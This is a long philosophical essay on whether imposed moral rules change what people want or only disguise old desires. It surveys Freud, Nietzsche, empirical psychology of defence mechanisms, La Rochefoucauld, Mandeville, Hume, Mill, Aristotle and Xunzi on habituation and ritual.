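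In Freud's account, the child takes his parents' authority into himself as his superego. Since he can't hide a wish from the superego as he could from his parents, wishing becomes as bad as doing. Giving up the act no longer frees him from guilt, because the wish persists. Freud says the child has exchanged the threat of unhappiness from outside for a lasting unhappiness within.

This explains why guilt continues, but not why it grows. Freud also claims that the aggression the boy does not express passes to his superego, which uses it against him. Each renunciation therefore makes his conscience more severe, and a more severe conscience demands further renunciations. Freud suggests that this aggression first came from the child's rage at the parents who denied him his earliest satisfactions. He could not take revenge on them, so he identified with them and turned the rage on himself. The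 harshness of his conscience would then reflect his own anger as well as theirs.

If Freud is right, a boy who never hits his sister may feel guiltier than one who sometimes does. Freud's evidence is that the most saintly people accuse themselves of the worst sins. He mentions, but does not refute, the simpler explanation that virtuous people have strict standards and that temptation grows when they never give in to it. He also observes that misfortune makes people search their consciences, and thinks they do this because they treat fate as a parent who has stopped loving them.

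Freud admits that a child treated very leniently can develop a very strict conscience, and adds that a strict upbringing also has a strong influence. Both statements may be true, but parents can predict little about their own children from a theory that can explain a severe conscience after either kind of upbringing. Freud's argument also depends on the wish persisting. If the boy stopped wanting to hurt his sister, his superego would have no wish to detect and no unused aggression to turn against him.

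### Must desire and morality conflict?

Miyasaki's *Nietzsche contra Freud on Bad Conscience* argues that guilt is inevitable for Freud but not for Nietzsche. Even sympathetic readers often reject the death drive in Freud's later theory, a tendency towards destruction and the end of all stimulation, but Miyasaki thinks Freud's pessimism follows without it. Freud equates pleasure with a reduction in stimulation, and other people constantly stimulate us and make demands on us. Living morally with them must therefore frustrate us, and sublimation can only be a lesser satisfaction that we accept to avoid a greater loss.

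On Miyasaki's reading, Nietzsche's drives have no fixed aim that morality could frustrate in this way. They express power by working against resistance, which many activities provide. Someone whose sexual drive goes into art has replaced one expression of power with another, not with an inferior substitute. Desire and morality can still conflict, but they need not. For example, a person may keep a promise out of pride, without guilt.

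The contrast between Freud and Nietzsche depends on how we resolve inconsistencies in their writing. Miyasaki (2004), in *Freud or Nietzsche*, acknowledges that Nietzsche often describes people as desiring domination, and that Freud later proposed a life drive that bonds people together. He argues that these passages conflict with each writer's basic principles. A reader who gives them more weight will find Freud and Nietzsche closer in their views. Popa and Reynolds are more hopeful about Freud's concept of sublimation, which they interpret as a maturing of the drives that depends on social conditions.

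Freud and Nietzsche, as Miyasaki reads them, disagree about whether rugby could be enough for the boy. Freud would expect him to go on missing something even if he played every day. Nietzsche would not, because hitting his sister was only one way for the boy to exert himself against resistance.

### Do people cover a desire with its opposite?

Experiments support a modest version of Freud's theory. People sometimes exaggerate the opposite of a trait they fear they have, take their anger out on bystanders, and show bodily signs of feelings they deny. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that blocked drives build up until people release them through substitutes.

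Baumeister, Dale and Sommer (1998), in *Freudian Defense Mechanisms and Empirical Findings in Modern Social Psychology*, reviewed research on seven ways people are supposed to protect themselves from unwelcome thoughts and wishes. They found ample evidence for reaction formation, denial and isolation (keeping a threatening thought apart from other thoughts and feelings). They also found that people project their faults onto others, but thought this might be a by-product of defence. People often imagine undoing what has happened, though this doesn't seem to protect them. The review found little support for displacement, the transfer of an impulse to a new target, and none for sublimation.

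Most of this research concerned threats to self-esteem, whereas Freud wrote mainly about forbidden sexual and aggressive wishes. This difference affects how to interpret one of the reviewed experiments, reported in Dutton and Lake's (1973) *Threat of Own Prejudice and Reverse Discrimination in Interracial Situations*. They gave white students who considered themselves unprejudiced false readings of their bodily responses, suggesting that they were prejudiced. These students later gave more money to a Black beggar than students who had not received this feedback, but not more to a white one. They evidently wanted to show that they weren't racist, but because the feedback was false, their generosity is no evidence of a hidden racist desire.

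Adams, Wright and Lohr (1996), in *Is Homophobia Associated With Homosexual Arousal?*, looked for hidden homosexual desire in homophobic men by measuring their arousal. They recruited 64 men who described themselves as exclusively heterosexual and used a questionnaire to class 35 as homophobic and 29 as not. The men watched explicit videos of heterosexual, lesbian and gay male sex while a gauge measured changes in penis circumference. Both groups responded to the heterosexual and lesbian videos, but only the homophobic group showed a significant increase during the gay male video. Of the homophobic men, 54 per cent had a definite response to that video, compared with 24 per cent of the others.

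The difference is large, but the sample was small and a physical response is not the same as a desire. The researchers noted that anxiety can increase arousal, so the homophobic men may have responded because the video disturbed them. A difference between two groups also does not show that hidden attraction caused the hostility.

Later studies disagree with one another. *Parental Autonomy Support and Discrepancies Between Implicit and Explicit Sexual Identities* (Weinstein, Ryan, DeHaan and colleagues, 2012) reports four studies that compared people's stated sexual orientation with their reaction times in a sorting task. People who called themselves straight but whose reaction times suggested same-sex attraction tended to be more hostile to gay people. The gap between the two measures was widest among those who remembered their fathers as controlling and homophobic. We would expect this pattern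 if a strict upbringing produced reaction formation, but the evidence about upbringing relies on people's memories of their parents.

MacInnis and Hodson (2013) tested men and women in *Is Homophobia Associated with an Implicit Same-Sex Attraction?* and found no evidence that hostility towards gay people reflects hidden same-sex attraction. Women with more implicit attraction to women tended to view gay people more favourably. The studies used different measures, and it isn't clear that the speed of a key press reveals what someone desires. Hidden attraction may explain some people's hostility, but the evidence does not justify suspecting it in everyone who condemns homosexuality.

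Cohen, Kim and Hudson (2018) avoided part of this difficulty in *Religion, Repulsion, and Reaction Formation* by trying to create the unwelcome feeling themselves. Protestants became more repelled by unconventional sexual practices after procedures designed to make those practices attractive, and more favourable towards African Americans after conditioning designed to produce an aversion to them. Non-Protestants did not show these reversals to the same degree. This is better evidence for reaction formation than the homophobia studies, because the experimenters knew which feeling they had tried to produce. It also suggests that reaction formation depends on what a person's culture has taught them to condemn. However, a brief reaction in a laboratory cannot show that a lasting desire remains underneath.

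### Do people repress feelings and discharge them elsewhere?

Repression was not among the seven mechanisms in the 1998 review. Holmes (1990), in *The Evidence for Repression*, examined sixty years of research and concluded that no controlled laboratory study had demonstrated repression. There is better evidence that people can be wrong about how upset they are. Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979), in *Low-Anxious, High-Anxious, and Repressive Coping Styles*, asked 40 male students to complete phrases, some of them sexual or aggressive. Among the men who reported little anxiety, those who scored high on a measure of defensiveness showed more bodily signs of stress than those who did not. However, the experiment does not show that the men had repressed a particular wish or that it would return in another form.

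The evidence for displacement has improved since 1998. In *Displaced Aggression Is Alive and Well*, Marcus-Newhall, Pedersen, Carlson and colleagues (2000) combined experiments in which people who had been provoked could take it out on someone other than the provoker. They found a moderate average effect of 0.54 standard deviations. A boy who cannot answer back to his father may well be nastier to his sister. But this could happen because he is still angry when he meets her, without any fixed quantity of aggression that must be released.

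If aggression did need discharging, attacking a substitute should leave people calmer. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) gave 600 students harsh criticism of an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly. The students who thought about their critic ended up angriest, and they were the most aggressive when they could blast the critic with noise. The control group was the least aggressive.

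*A Meta-Analytic Review of Anger Management Activities That Increase or Decrease Arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that excite the body had almost no effect overall (0.02). Jogging tended to increase anger, while ball games tended to reduce it, perhaps because people enjoy playing. The boy's parents may have other good reasons to send him to rugby, but they can't count on it to drain his aggression.

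In *Sublimation, Culture, and Creativity*, Kim, Zeppenfeld and Cohen (2013) presented what they called possibly the first experimental evidence for sublimation. In records from a long-running study of gifted Californians, Protestants whose sexual problems involved anxiety about taboos had achieved more creatively than Protestants with other sexual problems or none. In two experiments, the researchers then asked people to make sculptures, collages, poems and cartoon captions. Protestants did more creative work after the researchers had aroused sexual desires they considered unacceptable, made them suppress their anger, or shown them words connected with damnation. Arousing anger or attraction had this effect only if the feeling was forbidden or suppressed. Catholics and Jews did not show the same pattern.

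These results fit Freud's theory better than anything in the 1998 review, and they also fit Nietzsche's remarks on Christianity. But they show only one part of sublimation, that a forbidden feeling can improve creative work. Freud also holds that the work satisfies the original drive. A Protestant who feels guilty about lust might work harder just to feel like a better person, and his lust might be as strong afterward as before. The results also come from the same research group as the experiments on Protestants and reaction formation, so they need independent replication.

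Freud's claim that each renunciation makes conscience harsher is harder to test, because the process is supposed to take years. The nearest experiments concern moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel freer to behave badly. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) found that the effect became small or disappeared, depending on the method used to correct for unpublished results. Neither analysis suggests that behaving well usually makes people stricter with themselves. However, the experiments test the effect of one good deed in a laboratory rather than a childhood of obedience, and they measure what people do next, not how guilty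 they feel.

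## When is a new desire really the old one in disguise?

A new desire is an old one in disguise if the person has had only one desire all along, and whether he has depends on how we count desires. A boy who used to hit his sister and now tackles other boys has one desire if we count by drives, because he acts out of aggression in both cases. But if we count by what he wants to happen, he has two, because tackling other boys does nothing to his sister.

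A new desire is an old one in disguise only if the person still has it because it serves the old one, and doesn't realise this. Where the new desire came from is a separate question. Suppose a spy takes a job as a waiter so that he can watch a minister who lunches at the restaurant. The job is a disguise for as long as he keeps it in order to spy. If his government dismisses him and he stays on because he likes the work, he has become a waiter, even though he took the job to spy.

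### Virtues as disguised vices

The most general versions of the disguise claim are older than Nietzsche. The seventeenth-century French duke La Rochefoucauld began *Reflections; or Sentences and Moral Maxims* with the epigraph "Our virtues are most frequently but vices disguised." He calls humility a device of pride, by which people lower themselves in order to rise, and says that most men love justice only because they fear suffering injustice. He thinks that when one passion is ruined, another almost always grows out of it, and that what we call a cure is often only a change of disease. He adds that we get so used to disguising ourselves from others that we end up disguised from ourselves.

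La Rochefoucauld's boldest statement is a long maxim on self-love that he printed in 1665 and later withdrew. He says self-love can side with its enemies, take up the harshest austerity and even hate itself. When a person roots it out in one place, it settles in another, so that it "triumphs in its own defeat". He describes self-love as if it were a single schemer disguised as vanity, austerity or remorse, which assumes from the start that there is only one desire behind them. If "self-love" is only a name for a family of desires, a man who gives up gluttony out of vanity has exchanged one desire for another. Aimé Martin, an editor whose notes appear in the English edition, complained that La Rochefoucauld had to lump pride, vanity, interest and egotism together with self-love, which destroyed the unity of his principle.

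The maxims also contain exceptions. La Rochefoucauld writes that true friendship destroys envy and true love destroys flirtation, which sounds like a new desire replacing an old one. He also suggests that pure love, if it exists, lies at the bottom of the heart, hidden even from the person who feels it, so a hidden motive might be better than the one a person admits to. He is mostly scornful of moral teaching. He says that the usual education gives young people a second self-love, and that the precepts of philosophers such as Seneca have only built up pride. But he also says that the desire to deserve praise strengthens our good qualities.

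Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, based a theory of morality's origins on this suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* describes a 1714 essay in which he credits our ideas of virtue to skilful politicians who used pride and shame to promote useful behaviour. In his account, they could not pay everyone to behave well, so they told people that humans were nobler than animals because they could master their appetites. People then mastered their appetites to earn their own approval and other people's. Douglass quotes Mandeville's summary that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

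On this account, honesty comes from a different desire, pride, which has overcome greed, rather than from greed in a finer form. Liberty Fund (2020) explains that Mandeville distinguished self-love, the instinct to preserve oneself, from self-liking, an inflated opinion of oneself that constantly needs other people's approval. The disguise is the honest man's belief that he acts from love of virtue when he acts from self-liking. In *The Fable of the Bees*, Mandeville says that a well-bred gentleman takes the greatest pride in how skilfully he hides his pride, and that habits of hypocrisy learned from the cradle hide our self-love even from ourselves.

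People who want to be admired for their generosity have a reason to hide that wish, because others admire generosity less once they see that the giver wants admiration. They will be more convincing if they have hidden the wish from themselves too. A hungry person has no such reason to hide his hunger, because bread feeds him just as well when everyone knows he is hungry.

### Krishnamurti's ascetic

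The twentieth-century Indian speaker and writer Jiddu Krishnamurti thought that self-discipline prolongs the conflict it is meant to end. In *Suppression and Discipline*, he describes a visitor who had starved himself to quiet his mind, without success. He tells the man that we have to keep conquering whatever we overcome, and that substitution and sublimation are also ways of overcoming. A suppressed disease, he says, keeps appearing in different forms until we eradicate it. In a 1961 talk, *What significance has desire?*, he says that desire also survives suppression and takes "a different form of expression".

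Krishnamurti's *Is Asceticism Needed for Liberation?* describes a man who has spent thirty years fasting, meditating and denying himself every comfort. The man says that physical passion was not too difficult to overcome, but that other desires were harder to put away. He also admits that he enjoys the sense of power, and says that dominating oneself is much more exciting than conquering others. Krishnamurti replies that asceticism has its delights, just as worldliness does.

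This could have happened in at least three ways. The man's lust may have turned into a craving for mastery. He may have craved mastery from the start, and taken up self-denial partly because it suited him. Or he may have come to want mastery only after he found that success at self-denial thrilled him. His craving for mastery is lust in disguise only if the lust still exists, which is so only in the first case. If that case were true, we would expect his lust to return when self-mastery stopped satisfying him. When he meets Krishnamurti he is thoroughly frustrated, but he doesn't say that his lust has come back. This is weak evidence, since Krishnamurti wrote up the conversation himself. Still, the desires that remained after the lust had gone may have been separate from it.

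Krishnamurti's account of how desires begin suggests that an ascetic's desire for self-mastery is a new desire rather than an old one in disguise. In *Religions Have Told Us To Suppress*, he gives the example of someone who sees a blue shirt in a shop, touches it and pictures himself wearing it. He says desire is born when thought makes that image. If so, the ascetic's desire for mastery began when he first pictured himself as his own master.

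Krishnamurti does not think that desires are permanent, either. In the 1961 talk, he suggests that desire might wither away if we could leave it alone, without condemning or steering it. He expects discipline to preserve the conflict in which one part of a person fights another. A child's upbringing could change everything he wants and still leave him as divided as before. His parents might well count that as a failure, but not the kind that the disguise claim describes, because his desires would have changed.

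### Self-interest that restrains itself

The Scottish philosopher David Hume also thought that moral rules give people a subtler way to satisfy old passions, but he saw nothing hidden in the process. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he asks how people came to respect one another's possessions. Everyone wants goods for themselves and their family, but goods are scarce and easy to take from others. Hume argues that goodwill towards strangers is too weak to restrain this desire, and that only the desire itself can do so, "by an alteration of its direction". People restrain their greed because they notice that they will have more if they all leave each other's property alone.

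Hume, in *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, calls such rules "a more artful and more refin'd way of satisfying" the passions they restrain. The farmer who spares his neighbour's corn can say exactly why he does so. This separates Hume's account from Nietzsche's account of cruelty, which the quoted phrase could also describe out of context. Nietzsche's theatregoer could not go on enjoying his pity in the same way if he saw the cruelty in it. Hume's arrangement depends on openness, since each person has to see the common interest and know that the others see it, much as two men rowing a boat keep time without having promised anything. The neighbour will trust the farmer more if he knows that the farmer wants his own corn left alone.

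Self-interest is redirected here without being disguised. A refined desire therefore need not be hidden, and finding self-interest at the root of a man's honesty isn't enough to show that he deceives himself. Hume adds that it makes no difference here whether we call self-interest a virtue or a vice, since it restrains itself either way.

Hume's account becomes more complicated when honesty is against a person's interest. He admits that a single just act can harm both the public and the person who does it, as when a good man returns a fortune to a miser. In a large society, people also lose sight of their own interest in keeping the rules. He thinks sympathy and upbringing then support justice. We dislike injustice even when it doesn't affect us, because we sympathise with its victims, and we come to judge ourselves by the same standard. Parents also teach their children from infancy that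 honesty is honourable and cheating shameful. These feelings can become almost as firm as the principles most essential to our nature, and concern for reputation strengthens them further.

Suppose someone brought up in this way returns a purse he found on an empty road. He gains nothing by it and knows that nobody would have found out. The advantages of secure property can explain historically why his parents taught him honesty, but he isn't pursuing those advantages now. So Hume begins with an old desire taking a new direction, but ends with a motive that upbringing has strengthened until it can work against that desire.

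Hume also objects to writers who credit politicians with inventing virtue, and Mandeville is the obvious target. Hume argues that politicians can extend our moral feelings, but that if nature had given us none, words like "honourable" would be as meaningless to us as words in an unknown language. Mandeville could answer that nature gave us pride and shame, and that a proud person can understand "honourable" as "what people admire". But this isn't quite what the word means, because we can think an act honourable when everybody around us despises it.

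### Three replies

The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler gave the classic reply to people who find self-interest behind every kind act. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he grants that we take pleasure in getting what we want, but argues that this doesn't show the pleasure was what we wanted. A hungry man enjoys his dinner because he wanted food. Similarly, a woman who is delighted by her friend's recovery must already have wanted her friend to get well.

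Butler's point undermines one of Mandeville's best-known examples. In his essay on the origin of virtue, Mandeville says we deserve no credit for saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because we do it to spare ourselves the pain of watching. But it would not hurt us to watch unless we cared what happened to the baby. La Rochefoucauld comes close to seeing this. He says we follow our own taste or pleasure when we prefer our friends to ourselves, and adds that only this preference can make friendship true and perfect.

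The reply has limits, because some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, don't depend on a prior desire, and people do sometimes help others just to feel good. Butler's argument also applies to spite. If the boy is delighted whenever his sister is scolded, but feels nothing when she improves her behavior without a scolding, his pleasure is evidence that he wanted her to suffer. So enjoying an act doesn't show that someone did it selfishly, but exactly what he enjoyed can be good evidence of what he wanted.

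Butler's argument is about what a person wants at one time. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill explains how those wants might change. At first, we want money only for what it can buy. But because it keeps bringing us things we enjoy, many people come to want it for itself, and some would rather keep it than spend it. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way, valuing it first because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later for its own sake.

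The miser is a useful example because his love of money is not a disguised wish to buy things. He hoards his money and spends very little. But Mill also holds that people desire nothing except happiness, and he accounts for virtue by saying that it has become part of the happiness of those who love it. A defender of the disguise claim might fall back on psychological hedonism and conclude that the desire for pleasure was there all along, but that argument applies equally to desires that no moral rule has affected.

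In his advice on moral education, Mill says that to give someone a will to be virtuous, we should make him associate doing right with pleasure or doing wrong with pain. This could produce a boy who loves being kind to his sister, but it could equally produce one who dreads the guilt of being unkind and doesn't want her happiness for its own sake.

In "The Functional Autonomy of Motives" (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them. He insists that whatever motivates us must be at work in the present. A man who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A craftsman may keep working carefully long after his income has stopped depending on that care. Allport compares such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it.

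Allport's name for this phenomenon was better than his explanation of it. As part of his evidence, he cited an experiment in which rats scratched their ears because of an irritant and kept scratching more than usual after the irritation had healed. This shows that a habit can outlast its cause, but not that the rats had come to want to scratch for its own sake. Similarly, the banker who loves the sea may really be missing his youth or his old shipmates. To know whether his love of the sea is independent of them, we would have to find out whether a new ship and an unfamiliar crew would satisfy it.

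All the same, Mill and Allport identify an easy mistake to make when tracing moral feelings to their origins. The genetic fallacy is inferring what something is now from where it came from. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", but an atheist who says it isn't praying. Nietzsche traces guilt to debt and cruelty in the *Genealogy*, and in the same essay he warns that a thing's origin and its eventual purpose are entirely different. A motive's history can still be evidence. If a man first gave to charity for praise, we have more reason to suspect that he still wants praise than if he had never cared for it. But we need to check whether the old motive still influences him.

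### A theory that fits every case

Some versions of the disguise claim can't be tested. Mandeville lists many outward signs of pride, such as a militia captain's strut, then says that people who show no such signs may only be tired from gratifying their vanity. If the absence of a strut also counts as evidence of pride, whether exhausted or well hidden, nothing a person does could show that he isn't proud.

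The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that psychoanalysis ruled out no human behavior. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation. The theory's followers saw every case as support for it, but Popper thought this was its weakness.

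A claim that nobody can refute may still be true, but its opposite may fit the facts equally well. J. W. Willis Bund and J. Hain Friswell, who translated La Rochefoucauld's maxims into English, made this point against him by reversing his epigraph to read that our vices are most frequently virtues in disguise. With a little ingenuity, we could read a miser's greed as concern for his heirs and a bully's cruelty as a clumsy attempt to toughen the weak. Examples can't support either theory if both theories can explain all of them.

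The charge applies to the claim that every moral motive is a disguise, not to particular suspicions, which we can test. If someone says that a judge enjoys passing harsh sentences, we can look at whether he passes them even when a lighter one would protect the public better. La Rochefoucauld usually hedges with words like "often" and "most", and he says that the greatest mistake of insight is to go too far, rather than to fall short. So he would have to tell us which virtues are not disguised vices, and how he knows.

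### The anonymous donor

Suppose a man's parents and his church taught him to give to people in need, and praised him when he did. As a young man he gave to a children's hospital because he liked seeing his name on the donors' board. He now gives the hospital more each year and insists that nobody learn his name. He says, sincerely, that he wants to help the children.

He might want at least three things. He may hope that people will find out and admire him all the more. La Rochefoucauld says that to refuse praise is to wish to be praised twice. He may want to admire himself. Mandeville says in his essay on virtue that someone who does good in silence still enjoys contemplating his own worth, and that this pleasure is a sure sign of pride. Or he may care about the children. He would react differently to some changes in his situation depending on which of these motives he had.

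| What happens | He wants others to admire him | He wants to admire himself | He cares about the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend discovers his secret | Pleased | Indifferent, or annoyed that his gift is less pure | Indifferent |
| A richer donor meets the hospital's whole need | Disappointed | Disappointed | Relieved, and free to help elsewhere |
| A report suggests that his gifts do little good | Carries on if nobody else will read it | Avoids or disputes the report | Looks into it and moves his money |
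| He could do more good by paying for new drains | Prefers something more impressive | Prefers something that makes him feel generous | Pays for the drains |

The first row is the easiest to observe. If he drops hints about his giving, or gives less when no one could find out, he probably still wants an audience. If he gives just as much even then, that wish isn't what keeps him giving. La Rochefoucauld defines perfect courage as doing without witnesses what one would do in front of everyone, and by that standard his anonymity counts in his favour.

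It is much harder to rule out a wish to admire himself, because he always knows what he has done. The report on his gifts is probably the best test. If he mainly wants to feel generous, he has a reason not to read it, since it can only spoil the feeling. He might dread it just as much if he wants the children to get well, but he would read it anyway, because he would rather hear bad news than go on wasting money that isn't helping them.

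Even this test fails if he admires himself only for doing real good. He will then read the report, pay for the drains and welcome the richer donor, and admire himself for all of it. To separate the two motives completely, we would have to let him choose between two outcomes. In one, the children recover, but he will always believe he failed them. In the other, they stay ill, but he will always believe he saved them and will forget having chosen. If he wants only to admire himself, he should choose the second. Nobody can run this experiment, but people sometimes face something like the first option, as when a parent does what is best for a child and expects the child to always resent it.

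But a man who admires himself only for really helping has already changed a lot. As a young man he was satisfied with seeing his name on a board, but now he has to find out what the children need and provide it. His pride may depend on his caring about them, since he could hardly be proud of his kindness if he thought he didn't care.

The vain donor's motives are probably mixed. If admiration and concern for the children would each be enough to keep him giving, taking away either one will leave his gifts unchanged. So if he keeps giving after all hope of admiration has gone, he has some other motive strong enough to sustain his giving, but he may still be vain. His response to the hospital's needs could show whether that other motive is concern for the children. A vain man who has also come to care about sick children would be a counterexample to the claim that moral rules only disguise desires,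 provided that his training produced the concern and didn't merely uncover it.

We would learn least from a donor's anonymity if he gave through a bank payment he had set up years ago and forgotten. Mill points out that we often keep doing from habit what we once did from desire, so a forgotten payment is not evidence of vanity or kindness.

### What is left of the disguise claim

La Rochefoucauld and Mandeville are right that a person can be sincere, refined and well behaved and still be mistaken about what he wants. Disguise is most likely when a person can satisfy a desire only if he or his audience mistakes it for something better. Examples are the wish to be thought selfless and the enjoyment of cruelty by someone who condemns it. People have much less need to disguise greed when trading or aggression when playing rugby.

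The claim that imposed moral rules never change what people want, but only disguise it, has lost most of its support. A new desire can grow out of an old one, give the person pleasure and express the same broad drive without being the old desire in disguise. A defender of the claim can still suspect disguise in any particular case, but he has to name the old desire he suspects and say what the person would do differently without it.

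Butler, Mill and Allport show only that a desire that seems new could really be new. Misers and retired sailors acquired their desires without anyone intending it, and most people who handle money don't become misers. These examples don't show parents how to produce a love of kindness on purpose, or how often the attempt succeeds.

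## Can training from outside make a person want different things?

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, and the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who wrote roughly a century later, both thought that teachers could use habituation to deliberately instill the kind of new desire that a miser acquires by accident.

### Temperance and self-control

Aristotle says people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. He thinks people aren't born with the virtues, but nothing in their nature stops them from becoming virtuous. Nobody could train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, but people are "adapted by nature to receive" the virtues and develop them through habit.

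This sounds circular, because someone who does just acts seems to be just already. Aristotle answers that a pupil can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone tells him what to write. To act as a just person does, someone must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from a firm and settled character. A learner does the same acts without meeting these conditions, but Aristotle claims that doing them often leads him to meet the last two. Practice is therefore supposed to give him an intrinsic desire to act justly.

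For Aristotle, the sign that training has changed what a person wants is that he enjoys acting well. A man who gladly turns down a third helping is temperate, while one who turns it down and resents it is still self-indulgent. In a chapter of Book VII, *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, he adds the self-controlled man, whom older translations call "continent". Like the temperate man, he never does anything unreasonable for bodily pleasure, but he has bad desires and would enjoy giving in to them, which the temperate man would not.

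Self-control in this sense means suppressing bad desires. A person is temperate when better desires have replaced the bad ones. Anyone who claims that imposed moral rules only disguise what people want must therefore hold that moral training never makes anyone temperate, and that people who seem temperate are either controlling themselves or deceiving themselves.

Temperance strictly concerns food, drink and sex, but Aristotle thinks practice shapes anger too. He wants people to feel anger at the right time, towards the right people and to the right degree, but he thinks there is no right amount of spite. So if the boy's sister breaks his model aeroplane, a good upbringing may leave him as angry as any other boy, but he won't enjoy seeing her cry.

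### How practice could lead to enjoyment

Repetition alone doesn't explain why anyone would come to enjoy acting well. A child who has to eat cabbage every day may end up hating it. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that practice works because it teaches the learner something. In his example, parents tell a child that it is just to share his belongings, and at first he takes their word for it. They then guide him into sharing, and by doing it he discovers that they were right. On Burnyeat's reading, he has really learned that sharing is worth doing for its own sake only when he enjoys it for that reason, though he may still be unable to say why it is just. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle gave his lectures for people at this stage, who already liked acting well and needed to understand it better.

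Learning to enjoy difficult music is similar. A girl whose parents make her practise Bach may hear only a jumble at first. After a year she can follow two melodies at once, and she likes hearing one answer the other. Her pleasure comes from something in the music that she couldn't hear until she had practised. If her parents had given her a sweet after every piece, she might have come to like the piano because of the sweets instead. If kindness works the same way, the boy who has to help his sister up whenever she falls may notice one day that she no longer flinches when he comes near, and be glad of it.

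It may matter that the boy helps his sister up himself rather than watching someone else do it. *The Learner’s Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that a person who acts has a view of the action that an observer lacks, and that practice can change a learner's motives even if he didn't start with good ones. To help his sister, the boy has to work out whether she is hurt and what she wants from him, which a boy watching from across the garden can ignore.

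Howard Curzer, a specialist in Aristotle, rejects Burnyeat's account, in which nothing tempts a fully virtuous person as much as the brave or temperate act itself. Curzer argues in *To Become Good* (1998) that virtuous acts are not typically pleasant for learners, or even for virtuous people, and that moral progress comes from various kinds of pain associated with acting badly. Aristotle himself does not require a brave man to enjoy standing his ground, saying that he either delights in it "or at least is not pained".

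If training works through pain, though, it might teach only avoidance. Whether it does depends on what the learner finds painful. A boy who dreads being sent to his room has a reason to hide that he hurt his sister, but if he can't bear to hear her cry, he has a reason not to hurt her, and his discomfort is itself a sign that he cares about her. Aristotle thought a good education teaches children "to delight in and to be pained by the things that we ought".

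A more serious difficulty for Burnyeat is that practice doesn't settle what the learner will enjoy. A boy who has to look after his sister may find that he likes her company, but he may also find that he likes being in charge, or having her in his debt. His parents can influence this by pointing out how pleased she is, or by telling him what a good boy he is, but they can't be sure what he will come to enjoy. Burnyeat explains how imposed practice could create an intrinsic desire for the right thing, but doesn't show how often it does. Aristotle wasn't very hopeful about this. In the last book of the *Ethics* he says that most people obey fear rather than a sense of shame, and avoid bad acts because of the penalties.

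### Xunzi's steamed wood

Xunzi has a darker view of what people are like before training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that he uses "nature" for the faculties and desires people have from birth, and "artifice" for whatever they acquire through their own conscious activity. In chapter 23 of the book named after him, he says that human nature is bad and that any goodness in people comes from artifice. He thinks we are born fond of profit and prone to envy, and that if we follow these tendencies we end up fighting and robbing one another. He compares people to crooked wood, which has to be steamed and pressed against a frame to become straight, and says they need teachers and ritual in the same way.

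In the opening chapter, he uses a related image of a woodworker who steams a straight piece of timber and bends it into a wheel. The wood stays bent even after it has dried in the sun. If people are like this, they can pass the removal test because they no longer need the frame. Aristotle's stone is the opposite case, since it falls again as soon as the thrower lets go. The two comparisons illustrate what a believer and a sceptic would each expect to see, but they are not evidence about people.

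For Xunzi, ritual includes funerals, table manners, forms of address and rules about who goes first, as well as religious ceremony. One of his examples is a village drinking ceremony, in which the host fetches the guest of honour himself, the guests toast one another in order of age, and the host bows and sees the guest of honour out. Everyone gets a drink and learns that people can feast at leisure without becoming disorderly.

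In chapter 19 Xunzi says that the ancient kings created ritual because people who pursued their desires without limit fought over scarce goods and became poor. In the translation Sung gives in *Ritual in the Xunzi*, the kings meant ritual "to nurture people's desires" as well as to set boundaries to them. Ritual of this kind differs from the prohibitions that interested Nietzsche, because people who regularly satisfy a desire through ritual have less reason to look for a secret outlet for it.

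### What mourning does to grief

Xunzi's most detailed example is mourning for a parent. By custom it lasted into a third year, ending, he says, in the twenty-fifth month. The mourner wore coarse hemp, leaned on a staff, lived in a hut, ate gruel, and slept on brushwood with a clod of earth for a pillow. Meanwhile the family dressed the body and moved it farther from the living in stages, until it reached the grave. Xunzi says that if the family left the body as it was, it would become ugly, and they would feel disgust instead of grief. If they kept it close, they would grow used to it, then tired of it, and finally careless.

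Left to themselves, people would grieve very differently. Li's *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness* discusses passages in which Xunzi says that for some mourners the long mourning period passes like a galloping horse glimpsed through a crack in a wall, and that they would never stop if we let them follow their wishes. Others, whose parent died in the morning, have forgotten by evening. Ritual "trims what is too long, stretches out what is too short".

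The ritual gives the first kind of mourner a set end to her mourning. In the twenty-fifth month she goes back to ordinary clothes and food, so she doesn't have to decide when she has grieved enough, which might feel like a betrayal. It also gives her something to do with her grief. Xunzi compares the loss to a large wound that takes a long time to heal. The ritual doesn't forbid or redirect her feeling, and she knows what she feels and why, so there is nothing for her conscience to overlook.

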